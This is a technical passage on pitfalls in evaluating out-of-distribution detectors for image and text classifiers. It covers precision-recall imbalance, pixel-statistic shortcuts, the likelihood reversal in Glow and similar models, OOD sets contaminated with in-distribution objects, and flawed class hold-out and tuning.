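Precision is the share of flagged images that belong to the positive class, and recall is the share of that class that we flag. To compute average precision with OOD as the positive class, we rank all images by OOD score, take the precision at the position of each OOD image, and average these values. If the scores are random, OOD images make up about 26,032/36,032 of any long stretch from the top of the list, so the average precision is about 0.72. If we count the ID images as positives instead, it is about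 0.28.

The same imbalance affects useful scores. Suppose that at some threshold we flag a share t of the OOD images and a share f of the ID images. If π is the share of OOD images in the whole test, the precision is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The next table uses t = 0.8 and f = 0.1 with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The detector is equally good in every row.

| OOD set | OOD images | Average precision of a random score | Precision at the threshold |
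|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 5,640 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 test set | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| SVHN test set | 26,032 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| SVHN training set | 73,257 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The last row matters because Tiulpin and Blaschko list 73,257 SVHN images as their test set, which is the size of SVHN's training set. For their VGG16 ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN has an AUROC of 0.87 and an average precision of 0.97, while textures have 0.90 and 0.77. SVHN therefore looks far easier to detect than textures by average precision, but slightly harder by AUROC.

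In their results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, PreResNet164 ensembles of 7 and of 11 networks both have an AUROC of 0.94, but the average precision is 0.96 with 7 networks and 0.99 with 11. A smaller set of SVHN images in the 7-network experiment would explain the difference, though the paper doesn't mention one.

The distortion reverses when ID is the positive class. Yoon and Kim (2024) use that convention in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* for three evidential methods trained on CIFAR-10: the original EDL, a later variant called I-EDL, and their own DAEDL. The table gives their results in percent, with the values for a random score in the last row.

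| Method | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 80.6 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 84.3 |
| I-EDL | 87.6 | 83.6 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
| DAEDL | 89.1 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 88.2 |
| Random score | 50 | 50 | 28 | 50 |

I-EDL and DAEDL detect SVHN more easily than CIFAR-100 when measured by AUROC. CIFAR-100 looks easier for all three methods when measured by AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve), because a random score already gets an AUPR of 50 on CIFAR-100 but only 28 on SVHN.

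Builders can draw equal numbers of images from both sets, or report a random score's AUPR next to each result, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did in 2016. Either way, the paper has to state which class is positive. Papers that use these pairs often copy results from other papers. Yoon and Kim took some of their comparison figures from earlier work, as did Liu and colleagues. A copied AUPR is comparable only if both papers used the same proportions of ID and OOD images.

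### Swaps for regression and language models

Regression has no classes to keep apart, so we have to decide whether the second dataset should have usable targets. If we show the cell-counting network photographs of shoes, we can test only ranking, as with a CIFAR-10 classifier on SVHN. If both datasets have targets for the same quantity, we can also test error and coverage, which is usually more informative.

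The cell-nuclei task in the benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues is a swap of the second kind, because the target means the same thing at every hospital. For these swaps, a shared target meaning replaces the "no shared classes" rule. The inputs should differ in the stated way, while the target keeps its definition, unit and preferably its range. If the range also changes, a failure is as hard to explain as in the mixed splits from materials science.

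Differences in labelling are harder to notice. Suppose a second laboratory's counts are 10% higher than the first's because it includes partly visible cells at the edge of the image. Where the first laboratory would count 150 cells, the second would count 165. A network that reproduces the first laboratory's counts perfectly will predict 150, and an interval extending 5 cells either side will miss the second laboratory's count. Having both laboratories label a few of the same images would reveal the problem.

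Text swaps often keep the classes as well. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative and used consumer product reviews as the OOD set. The AUROC was 95%, and the classifier's average confidence on the product reviews was 62%. But product reviews are also positive or negative, so the classifier can label them correctly, and low confidence is not automatically appropriate. An average confidence of 62% would be about right if the classifier labeled 60% of the product reviews correctly, but far too low if it labeled 90% correctly. The builder therefore has to measure accuracy on the second dataset before treating a high AUROC as a success.

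They also trained a network to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, which they say is because weblogs are more like newspaper prose. The same part-of-speech labels apply to weblogs, so 61% may be reasonable if the network labels them almost as accurately as newspaper articles.

The same reasoning applies to a language model fine-tuned on one set of questions and tested on another. Suppose we fine-tune a model on school science questions with four options, A to D, and test it on law questions in the same format. The shared letters are harmless because "B" has no meaning outside its own question. But the two sets must not share questions or the knowledge needed to answer them. It is hard to guarantee that they share no knowledge, since the model probably learned some law before fine-tuning.

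High uncertainty on the law questions is therefore right only if the model answers them badly. Suppose its average confidence is 82% on both sets. If it answers 80% of the questions in each set correctly, an AUROC near 0.5 is desirable. If it answers only 55% of the law questions correctly, the same AUROC indicates a serious fault. We can distinguish these cases by measuring accuracy and calibration on both sets.

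Paired sets of questions should have the same number of options, the same instructions and the same layout, just as paired sets of images should match in size and colour. A model that guesses evenly gives each option a probability of 25% when there are four options and 20% when there are five. If only the law questions had five options, their maximum probabilities could be lower for that reason alone, and the AUROC would rise even though the model hadn't recognised anything unfamiliar.

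## When simple image statistics give the answer away

Two image datasets nearly always differ in ways unrelated to their classes. One may be brighter, have more contrast or plainer backgrounds, or have been compressed or resized with different software. A detector can use any of these differences to tell the datasets apart without representing what the images show.

Ahmed and Courville showed this with a model of pixel colours alone. They fitted a mixture of three normal distributions to the pixel values in each colour channel of CIFAR-10, then scored new images by their likelihood under the mixture. This model can't represent shapes, yet it compared well with the methods in recent papers on four of the five OOD sets below.

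| OOD set for CIFAR-10 | Average precision |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes), cropped | 58.1% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN (also scenes) | 99.2% |

With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, a random score would have an average precision of about 50%. Cropped LSUN was the exception because most of the crops are patches of nearly uniform colour and texture. Even there, the total edge strength of each image gave an average precision of about 87.5%.

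### Cropping and resizing

The two LSUN rows come from the same collection of photographs, so the difference between 58% and almost 100% comes from whether the photographs were cropped or shrunk. Part of that difference is due to content, since a shrunken photograph shows a whole scene and a crop may show only a piece of wall. But the resizing method can also leave artifacts in the image.

Suppose we shrink a photograph from 256 × 256 pixels to 32 × 32, so that each new pixel replaces a block of 64 old ones. If every old pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 8 brightness levels, averaging each block reduces the noise to 1 level. Keeping one pixel from each block instead leaves the noise at 8 and makes edges jagged. If the makers of the ID set averaged blocks and we keep single pixels, a detector can recognise our OOD images by their roughness.

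The builder should start from the original OOD images and shrink them in two or three ways. If the AUROC changes much, the score depends on the resizing, and the paper should report the full range of AUROCs. Where full-size originals exist for both datasets, the builder can resize both with the same program.

### House numbers that looked more familiar than the training data

The best-known example of this problem involves generative models, which learn the distribution of the images themselves, p(x). Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), used as an OOD score, often ranks images the wrong way round on the standard pairs, even though images unlike the training data ought to have a low probability. They used Glow, which turns an image into Gaussian noise through reversible steps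 and can therefore compute p(x) exactly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.39 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST test images | 2.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.83 |

Bits per dimension is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more probable. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. The gap of 1.07 bits between the first two rows therefore adds up to about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers, which the model was not trained on.

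Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10 after training on CIFAR-10. Averaging five Glow models didn't help, and stopping training early wouldn't have either, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. A Glow model trained on SVHN, however, did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

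That asymmetry is a warning sign, because a score that ignores the training data has AUROCs that add up to 1 when the two datasets swap roles. In a later replication, Glow's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.083. Even a perfect result in the other direction would bring the sum to only 1.083, compared with 1.93 for the deep ensembles in the previous section.

### The variance argument

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the reversal by the smaller spread of SVHN's pixel values. For a one-dimensional example, suppose a model has learned a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The average log-likelihood is −1.42 for the training data and −1.04 for the OOD data, which lie closer to the peak. If we train on the narrow data instead, the averages are −0.73 for the narrow data and −2.23 for the wide data,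 so the ranking is correct. With −log p(x) as the score, training on the wide data gives an AUROC of 0.30 in one dimension and practically zero in 100 independent dimensions.

For images, the argument asks when the average log-likelihood is higher on another dataset Q than on the training distribution P.

1. Near a point x₀, approximate the log-likelihood by its value, slope and curvature: log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀH(x − x₀). Here g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, both at x₀.
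2. Average this over Q and over P, then subtract. The constant log p(x₀) cancels.
3. Assume that both datasets have mean x₀, so that the slope term disappears. What remains is ½ Tr[H(Σ_Q − Σ_P)], where the Σs are the covariance matrices.
4. Simplify H by using a version of Glow whose steps stretch or shrink space by the same factor for every image. Each colour channel c then contributes −α_c²/(2s²) times the difference in total pixel variance. The α_c come from the learned weights, and s² is the variance of the Gaussian noise.
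5. Insert the measured variances, which are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN's three channels and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10's. The difference is (12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²)/(2s²).

Squares can't be negative, so the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the model learns. It also predicts that reducing an image's contrast will raise its likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues moved the pixels of both datasets towards mid-grey, and the likelihoods rose.

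The argument has gaps, as they acknowledge. The approximation is accurate only near x₀, and the two datasets' means are only roughly equal. Step 4 also holds the amount of stretching constant, but in ordinary Glow, variation in stretching produced most of SVHN's advantage. The simplified version still shows the reversal, so variation in stretching can't be the whole cause.

### Complexity and background

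Variance doesn't depend on how pixels are arranged. A smooth gradient and the same pixels in random order have equal variance, but the gradient is much easier to predict. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argued that this kind of simplicity is the main cause of the reversal. They averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, then enlarged them back to the original size. The likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose at every step towards a single flat colour.

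They then measured complexity by the size of an image after lossless compression. Across 12 datasets, its correlation with the likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

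Suppose a house number needs 2.4 bits under the model and compresses to 2.3, while a CIFAR-10 photograph needs 3.5 and compresses to 4.5. The likelihood alone makes the photograph look more unusual. S is 0.1 for the house number and −1.0 for the photograph, so it correctly ranks the house number as more unusual. Serrà and colleagues interpret S as a likelihood ratio, because a compressor implicitly assigns a probability of 2 to the power −L to an input it compresses to L bits.

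These are their AUROCs for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD set | Negative log-likelihood | S |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-10's own test images | 0.564 | 0.618 |

Serrà and colleagues used the training images as the ID set. In the last row, Glow with S partly separates these from new images of the same kind, so 0.618 is a fairer baseline for the other rows than 0.5. This makes the 0.736 on CIFAR-100 much less impressive. The results also depend on the compressor. With Fashion-MNIST as the ID set and MNIST as the OOD set, S had an AUROC of 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

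Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blamed the background instead. They split an image into background and meaningful pixels and assumed the two parts are independent, so that p(x) = p(background) × p(meaningful part). MNIST digits have large black backgrounds, which are easy to predict. Under a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, the likelihood correlated at 0.85 with the share of black pixels, and the AUROC for detecting MNIST was 0.089.

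To cancel the background term, Ren and colleagues trained a second model on the same images after replacing a random share of the pixels, usually 10% to 20%. This damages the objects more than the overall statistics, so the second model learns mostly background. Scoring each image by its log-likelihood under the first model minus its log-likelihood under the second raised the AUROC to 0.994. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.930. They chose the share of pixels to replace using other OOD data, which a user may not have.

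The two accounts overlap, because a plain background makes an image compress well, and they share a weakness. According to *Resultant* (2024), the ratio improves the average gap between ID and OOD images only if the background model gives the OOD images a higher likelihood than the ID images. If the OOD images are busier than the training images, the correction works in the wrong direction. This probably happened in one of Serrà and colleagues' tests. TinyImageNet images tend to compress slightly less well than CIFAR-10 images, and with PixelCNN++ instead of Glow, the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.589.

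Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method and not just a fix. The method in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) treats likelihoods that are either too high or too low as suspicious. It needs batches of images from one source. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity strongly affects diffusion models too, so newer generative models haven't removed the underlying problem.

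Ren and colleagues found the same effect in DNA. They trained a model on sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of G and C in a sequence, and the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755. The experiment also suggests that a method's score on a standard image pair may be a poor guide to its performance on other data. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest training class, reached an AUROC of 0.942 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST but 0.525 on the bacteria, close to chance.

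### A control anyone can run

A builder can measure how much simple statistics give away before training any network.

1. Take both test sets after cropping and resizing, but before normalisation.
2. For each image, compute the mean intensity, the variance of the pixel values and the file size after lossless compression.
3. Use each statistic as an OOD score and compute its AUROC. If the result is below 0.5, subtract it from 1, since the aim is to find out whether the statistic separates the sets in either direction.
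4. Repeat with each statistic's distance from its ID average, in case the OOD images are unusual in both directions.
5. Report the highest value beside the method's own AUROC.

Serrà and colleagues published the file-size values for CIFAR-10. The table lists these values, in whichever direction works better, next to the AUROCs of the PreResNet164 ensembles that Tiulpin and Blaschko trained.

| OOD set for CIFAR-10 | Compressed file size | Deep ensemble |
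|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.00 | – |
| SVHN | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Traffic signs | 0.64 | – |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.59 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

On SVHN, an ensemble of 11 networks did only slightly better than file size, and the VGG16 ensemble, at 0.87, did worse. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different in-distribution images. The file sizes may not be exactly reproducible, because the paper attributes them to PNG but the values of S beside them match its FLIF results.

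Because the control value is high, an AUROC of 0.94 on SVHN is weak evidence that a method recognises unfamiliar objects. It doesn't prove that the method relies on file size, though. The ensembles also did well on CIFAR-100, where file size is useless, so they must have used something else there.

The builder can sort the images into bins by file size and compute the AUROC within each bin that contains both ID and OOD images. The average across bins should weight each bin by its number of ID-OOD pairs. If a method's AUROC is 0.94 overall and averages 0.92 within bins, differences in file size explain little of its success. If the within-bin average falls to 0.60, they may explain most of it. A drop is not conclusive, because house numbers are simpler objects than trucks, so some of the difference in file size reflects content.

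### Test sets with matched appearance

The most direct remedy is to take the ID and OOD images from one dataset. Which differences should count as anomalies depends on the task. In Ahmed and Courville's example, a bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should still identify the bed. For object recognition, they recommend class hold-out, which withholds each class in turn and averages the results. Besides CIFAR-10, they propose using five groups of closely related ImageNet classes. The table gives the average precision of maximum softmax probability as an OOD score.

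| Dataset | Classes | Random score | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 34.9% |
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% |

The pixel-colour model that had scored up to 99.8% on the swaps got 11.2% on the CIFAR-10 version, hardly better than chance. Holding out classes therefore removed nearly all the information that pixel colours gave about which images were out of distribution. The test also left the CIFAR-10 classifiers plenty of room to improve. Their average precision rose from 34.9% to 40.2% when Ahmed and Courville also trained them to predict how far an image had been rotated.

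Matching is never perfect, even within one dataset. People usually photograph ringneck snakes in someone's hand and race cars on a track, so a detector could recognise a held-out class by its setting. Ahmed and Courville therefore advise against a single fixed split. Results also vary greatly by class, from 14.1% with automobiles held out to 49.1% with deer, so one split could make a method look good or bad by luck. Using multiple splits requires training one network for each held-out class, or several per class to measure random variation.

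In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues generate two sets of test images, one that resembles the training data only in appearance and another that resembles it only in meaning.

They match appearance by minimising a distance between the features that a trained image network computes for a generated image and for a training image. They change the meaning by maximising the mutual information of an ensemble of classifiers, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If one classifier is certain of "cat" and another is certain of "dog", the average prediction is 50-50. Its entropy is 0.69 and each separate entropy is 0, so the mutual information is 0.69. If both classifiers predict 50-50, the mutual information is 0. For CIFAR-10, they keep images with mutual information between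 0.2 and 0.6, to exclude those that are too close to the training classes or too strange. For the set that matches only in meaning, they reverse both aims and use a model that transforms existing training images.

Deep ensembles and vision transformers did consistently worse on these images than on the standard pairs. A harder test was useful because vision transformers had already exceeded 99.5% AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But models that did better on the new sets also tended to do better on the standard ones, which suggests that rankings on the standard pairs are often sensible despite the pairs' faults. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that a separate OOD dataset may be unnecessary. This conclusion is hard to accept fully because the ensemble's disagreement determines which images count as new in meaning. An unfamiliar object that all its classifiers classify as a cat with high confidence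 would never enter the test set, though such objects are the most dangerous kind. Generated images may also carry traces of the generator, so they need to be checked for simple statistical differences like any other set.

*ImageNet-OOD* uses real photographs from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection to which the usual ImageNet classes belong. Its builders removed by hand any classes that were ambiguous in meaning or appearance. The ID and OOD images come from the same collection, which avoids unnecessary differences in style. On this set, many recent detectors lost their advantage over older ones, and many responded more to covariate shift than to semantic shift. The photographs still have ImageNet's biases, and the builders do not claim that good results guarantee safety in critical uses.

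Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found more mixed results when they graded test images by the size of each shift. Most detectors improved markedly as the semantic shift grew, so they do respond to meaning. Some also flagged images with a large covariate shift. Grading lets readers see which kind of shift changes the score, which a single near or far set does not.

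### Far pairs as a minimum test

Ahmed and Courville concede that swaps between datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN might serve as "very preliminary reliability certification" and help diagnose odd failures. The likelihood reversal supports this, since it was found on a pair that should have been easy to tell apart.

Far pairs are also a fair stand-in for gross input errors, such as a covered lens, a broken sensor or images from the wrong folder. A detector that fails on these is unfit for use, however well it separates similar species. Glow is an example. It gave flat-coloured images, which are roughly what a covered lens produces, the highest likelihood of any images that Serrà and colleagues tested. When the aim is to catch gross errors, it doesn't matter that a simple statistic gives the answer away. Compressed file size separated flat-coloured images from CIFAR-10 perfectly, so an engineer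 who only needs to catch a covered lens could use a file-size check instead of a neural network.

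## When the test set is not new to the model

An OOD set can be a bad test if the model or the detector has already been exposed to its contents, even when the set matches the training data in brightness, file size and style. This can happen in four ways, which bias the results differently.

| Fault | Example | Usual effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The OOD images contain ID objects | An "unfamiliar" scene has a familiar object in the background | Too low |
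| A trained class carries the OOD label | Memos count as OOD for a network trained on memos | Too low, sometimes below 0.5 |
| The builder tunes the detector on OOD data | The detector learns from some SVHN images before a test on others | Too high |
| The model met similar data in pretraining | A "new" animal was common in the web images it learned from | Often too high, but hard to establish |

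### Familiar objects in the OOD images

The standard ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, and it is hard to find photographs that contain none of them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) checked 400 random images from each of a dozen OOD sets for ImageNet and counted those that showed an ID object, ignoring unclear images. The table gives six of the sets, most of which *OpenOOD* also uses.

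| OOD set | Share with ID objects | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 |

Some of these images come from a class that should have been left out of the OOD set, such as "hayfield" in Places, because "hay" is an ImageNet class. Others have a label that doesn't overlap with any ID class but still show an ID object, such as a plate beside a table knife. Comparing class names can catch only the first kind.

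We calculated the last column as follows. Suppose a share q of the OOD set is indistinguishable from ID data, and a detector ranks all the other OOD images above every ID image. We draw one OOD image and one ID image at random. With probability 1 − q the OOD image is really new and scores higher. With probability q it is effectively another ID image, so it has an even chance of scoring higher. Therefore

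AUROC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2.

If 20% of the images in an OOD test set are actually ID, a perfect detector reaches an AUROC of only 0.90. Another common measure is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images. A perfect detector would score 0 on a clean set, but 0.95q on a set where a fraction q of the images are ID. For the Species dataset, that score would be 54%.

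A detector can exceed this ceiling by mistakenly giving the contaminated images high OOD scores, perhaps because the ID object is small or the background is odd. Suppose 20% of the OOD images contain ID objects. A strong detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on the clean images and scores the contaminated ones like ID images, so its AUROC on those is 0.5. Its total is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. A weaker detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on both groups has a total of 0.90, so it ranks higher.

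Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, an ID class, and the benchmark counted this as an error. An older network, ResNet-50, predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a correct OOD detection. When the team removed the ID images from their Species sample, the share of OOD images that the transformer accepted fell by 25.6 percentage points with maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 with Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

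The team then built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's top five predictions shown as a reminder of the 1,000 ID classes. They removed any image that was ambiguous or showed even part of an ID object. An image also had to fall outside every name listed for an ImageNet class. This rule excluded Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet class lists "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species.

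Method rankings changed on NINCO. For one vision transformer, the best method on the older sets was ViM, which combines a network's internal features with its outputs. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance came first, and its variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, moved from sixth to second. NINCO also contains different classes from the older sets, so I would not attribute the whole change to cleaning. The before-and-after comparison on Species is better evidence of the effect of contamination.

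A clean set can still be very hard. The same transformer with Mahalanobis distance accepted 98% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals, which it often misclassified as sea lions. A classifier trained with a fur-seal class labelled 92% of them correctly, so the images contain enough information to tell the two apart. Bitterwolf and colleagues also supply 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain black ones, which cannot contain ID objects. With ConvNeXt, another image network, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black image.

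Researchers who can't clean a whole OOD set can inspect 400 random images from it. If 20% contain ID objects, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so the AUROC ceiling is roughly between 0.88 and 0.92. The paper should report this ceiling next to the measured AUROC.

### Holding out a class correctly

Class hold-out needs no second dataset, but it is easy to leave the held-out class in some part of the pipeline. To hold out cats from CIFAR-10, we would do the following:

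1. Choose the class before training, and look for cats in images with other labels.
2. Remove the 5,000 cat images from the 50,000 training images before setting any aside for validation, so that both sets are free of cats, as with a withheld label range.
3. Build a network with nine outputs and train it from new random weights. Weights from a ten-class network would keep what it learned about cats.
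4. Fit the detector on the nine remaining classes only. This covers class means, covariances, stored neighbours and thresholds.
5. Test on the 9,000 test images of the nine classes as ID data and the 1,000 cat test images as OOD data.
6. Repeat for every class, with several random starts, and report each class separately.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a July 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, shows what can happen when the OOD class stays in the training data. The detector switches off parts of a document classifier in 25 ways and records how its internal representation changes. It then measures how far these changes lie from those for the training documents. With memos as the OOD class, its AUROC was 0.326. But the test was badly built, because the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them. It was therefore reasonable for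 the detector to score memos as more typical than new documents from the ID classes.

Balachandran then deleted the memos, retrained the network and refitted the detectors.

| | New detector | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memos in the training data | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Memos removed | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

The last column is the AUROC of a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups. It is only a check, since a real detector has no labelled OOD examples. The classifier separated memos perfectly even when all the detectors did badly, because the network had learned during training to distinguish memos from other documents.

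Balachandran turned this contrast into a test for the fault. It uses the features from the network's last hidden layer and flags an OOD set if two conditions hold:

- The supervised classifier has an AUROC of at least 0.95.
- The better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours has an AUROC below 0.65.

A new class that is merely hard to detect should often fail the first condition, because the network never learned to separate it. In a test on newsgroups, for example, posts about Mac hardware were new to the network. The detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, but the supervised classifier reached only 0.88.

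To validate the test, Balachandran used two kinds of network, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, and created 20 cases in which a trained class or group of classes was labeled OOD. The test flagged 18 of them, missing CIFAR-10's cats with both kinds of network. It also wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases, a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. That pair is hard, but no trained class was labeled OOD. The 52 cases are not independent because they come from four trained networks. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from 70% to 97%.

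The test did less well on the case that inspired it, flagging the memos in only two of five training runs when it used the document network's ordinary features. It worked clearly only on the new detector's own measurements, so the fault may be present even when the test doesn't flag it.

In 20 of the clean cases, Balachandran removed the class from the detector's reference data but did not retrain the network. The better detector's AUROC rose to between 0.81 and 1.00, and to at least 0.99 for every CIFAR-10 class. This shows that the reference data caused the low scores. But a builder who refits the detector and keeps the old network will probably get an AUROC that is too high, because the network has already learned to put the "new" class in its own cluster.

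Balachandran also ran the test on 24 standard pairs of datasets and got one flag, the same false alarm as before. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because a separately collected dataset does not normally enter the detector's reference data. However, the test can miss datasets that share classes. It did not flag CIFAR-10 paired with STL-10 for either network, although STL-10 shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. If the classes are equally common, a perfect detector of new classes would score only 1 − 0.9/2 = 0.55 on this pair. The better detector scored 0.80 with one network and 0.77 with the other, presumably because the images differ in style.

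### Held-out classes that overlap the others

An AUROC below 0.5 can also occur when the builder has followed every step. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, argue that this happens when the held-out class lies among the other classes in the space where the detector measures distance. They propose a measure of overlap, the average share of an image's k nearest neighbours that belong to a different class:

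L = (1/m) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ 1{yⱼ ≠ yᵢ},

where i runs over the m images, j over the k nearest neighbours of image i, and y is the class. If eight of a cat's ten nearest neighbours are not cats, that cat contributes 0.8. With ten equally common classes, completely random mixing would give about 0.9.

Researchers held out each of the ten classes in Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet, one at a time. They ran three standard anomaly detectors, without the remaining classes' labels, on raw pixels and on the compressed codes of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct images.

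| Dataset | Representation | Overlap L | Share of AUROCs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Codes | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Codes | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette | Codes | 0.84 | 50% |

Reversing the score would not fix the results on CIFAR-10, because it would improve detection for the classes below 0.5 but worsen it for those above, and nobody knows in advance which kind of anomaly will appear. Ascárate and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the overlap before treating class hold-out as evidence of general anomaly detection.

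Three datasets are too few to establish how well L predicts reversed results. The two Fashion-MNIST rows have almost the same overlap but very different shares of reversed results, so something besides overlap also affects that share. The results also provide little evidence about a classifier trained with labels, whose features separate the classes far better than pixels do. For such a classifier, the builder should compute L on the classifier's features.

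This measure is unlikely to catch a trained class with the wrong label, since such a class usually forms its own cluster and has a low L. In Balachandran's reimplementation, it separated the 20 faulty cases from the 32 clean ones with an AUROC of 0.52. Although Balachandran also created the competing test, this result is what we would expect from the measure's definition.

### Tuning on the same kind of OOD data

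Some detectors learn from OOD examples. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trains a small network to turn three measurements from a CIFAR-10 classifier into one OOD score. The OOD examples for training are 5,000 images from the SVHN test set and 2,000 images of random noise. Ray tests on the remaining 21,032 SVHN test images, so no image is used for both training and testing.

The final version had an AUROC of 0.937 on SVHN. This result supports the claim that the detector recognises new house numbers after learning from 5,000 others, which is useful to someone who expects house numbers and has examples of them. It does not show that the detector would recognise an unfamiliar kind of image, because the small network had already learned that house numbers are OOD and only the individual test images were new to it.

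Random noise has the same problem, so CIFAR-100 is the only OOD data new to the small network. In the next table, "class-tightening" is an extra training term that pulls each class's features together.

| Method | OOD examples used | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray's method with class-tightening | SVHN and noise | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 |
| The same | Noise only | 0.922 | 0.891 | 1.000 |
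| Final version, without class-tightening | SVHN and noise | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 |
| Deep ensemble | None | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 |

According to the paper's text, leaving out SVHN lowered the SVHN result to 0.891, but the paper's table lists that figure for CIFAR-100. The SVHN result was slightly higher without the SVHN examples. Each of these variants had only one run, and repeated runs of the first had a standard deviation of 0.013 on SVHN, so the table shows no gain from tuning on SVHN. The noise-only result of 0.922 is also the better evidence about SVHN as an unfamiliar dataset.

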